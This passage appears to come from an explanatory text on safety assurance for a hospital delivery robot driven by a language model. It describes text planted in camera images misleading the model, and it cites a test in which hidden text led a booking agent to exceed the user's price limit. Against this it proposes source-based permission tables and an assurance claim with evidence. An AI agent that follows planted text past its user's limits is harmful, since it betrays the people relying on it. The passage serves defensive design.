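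Such text can cause a belief error by changing the model's answer about the ward, or a specification error if it ends up in the goal or a constraint. In Palumbo and colleagues' travel-booking test, for example, hidden text led the agent to exceed the user's price limit.

Measured error rates are a poor guide to how a check will perform against an attacker. The vision model's rate of 1 miss in 20 is an average over ordinary scenes, whereas an attacker looks for the scenes in which it fails. The same text can also mislead several checks at once if they all use language models. Text can't mislead a door sensor, which is another reason to include one.

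*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 80 papers on the security of language-model agents and lists several points at which a system can intervene. It can label each input with its source on arrival, track which source each belief came from, quarantine doubtful beliefs and check permissions before each action. The survey found that existing defences concentrate on the agent's beliefs and intentions and neglect the permission check.

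For the hospital robot, the source of a statement can determine what it may change.

| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| identified member of staff | the errand's goal and extra prohibitions |
| cleaners' sign-off system | `confirmed_clear` |
| camera images, including any text in them | `cleaning_seen` and the positions of objects |
| documents found during an errand | nothing, until a person has reviewed them |

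Code outside the language model has to enforce this table. A fact derived from several sources should get only the permissions that all of them have. Otherwise, a summary could make a sentence from a noticeboard look like a staff instruction. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that would store raw sensor data alongside the corresponding beliefs so that a robot could explain its decisions. An engineer could use the same log to trace a false fact back to a particular image.

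The designer should also keep instructions apart from observed text. One call to the model translates the nurse's sentence and receives no images. A separate call receives the image and a fixed question, and code accepts only the answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". Text in the scene can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't introduce a new goal. This restores the most useful property of the fixed-label classifier while keeping a much more flexible model.

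Shi and colleagues argue that no program can determine, for every agent and every input, whether the input will make the agent break its permissions. If so, a perfect filter for planted text is impossible, but the hospital doesn't need one if it limits what the text can change. `cleaning_seen` can only keep the robot out of a ward, so planted text that produces a false "yes" causes a detour, and a false "no" still can't create a clearance. An attacker could delay deliveries by making every ward look wet, so the hospital should investigate a sudden rise in detours.

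### An assurance claim for the hospital robot

The hospital can now state what it knows about the robot and the conditions under which that knowledge holds. It needs separate claims for wet floors and for instructions because the evidence for each is very different. The numbers below are illustrative.

According to the wet-floor theorem, the robot is never in a ward during cleaning if it enters a ward only while it believes the ward is clear and the first three assumptions in the table hold. Model checking establishes that the decision program meets the entry condition. The fourth assumption connects the theorem to the hospital's policy.

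| Assumption | Evidence | Check during errands | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knows when it is about to enter a ward. | 3,000 approaches to ward doors, no error | marker on the floor, with its own sensor | new map or moved marker |
| Cleaners sign a ward off only when the floor is dry, and before starting again they withdraw the sign-off and see any robot out. | 3,000 observed cleanings, no lapse | door sensor and camera | new cleaning routine or contractor |
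| The robot stops outside if the clearance disappears. | 3,000 stops with full racks, no failure | measured speed and distance | new wheels, brakes or heavier loads |
| The written rule expresses the cleaning policy. | review by infection-control staff, and standing examples | none | new policy or a disputed errand |

By the rule of three, each of the first three assumptions fails at most about 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence. Adding these limits gives a failure rate of at most 0.3% for an errand during cleaning, whether or not the failures are related. Confidence in this total is at least 85%, rather than 95%, because each of the three limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

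The hospital shouldn't multiply the 0.3% by the miss rate of the door sensor and camera unless it has measured how often they fail together with the cleaners' procedure. It also can't include the fourth assumption in the sum, because a wrong standing rule fails every time the relevant situation occurs until somebody corrects it, not on a random 0.1% of errands.

The language model doesn't appear in this table because it can't grant a clearance or change the standing rule. It is central to the claim about instructions:

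- **Claim:** the module writes the goal and any extra prohibition as the speaker intended in at least 94% of instructions, with 95% confidence.
- **Evidence:** 960 correct translations out of 1,000 recorded instructions, judged by the staff who gave them.
- **Version:** the exact model, prompts, parser and list of predicates used in the test.
- **Operating conditions:** spoken English, day and night shifts, the four wards on the current map, and errands that carry samples.
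- **Check during errands:** the destination must match the laboratory order.
- **Retest:** after any change of version or conditions, or if nurses correct more than 6% of a month's translations.

No theorem supports the 94%, which comes only from the recorded instructions.

The operating conditions matter as much as the percentages. Li, Ji and colleagues use perception contracts to find the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. The hospital can similarly test in dim corridors and crowded wards and record where performance drops. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning contracts and updating them as the model and its surroundings change. They also want components to report "unknown" when operating outside their stated conditions.

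Deliveries can continue during a retest. If the hospital hires a new cleaning contractor, the assumption about sign-offs is in doubt, so the wards should count as closed until the test is complete. The robot can still take every sample through the corridor, which adds 3 minutes per errand.
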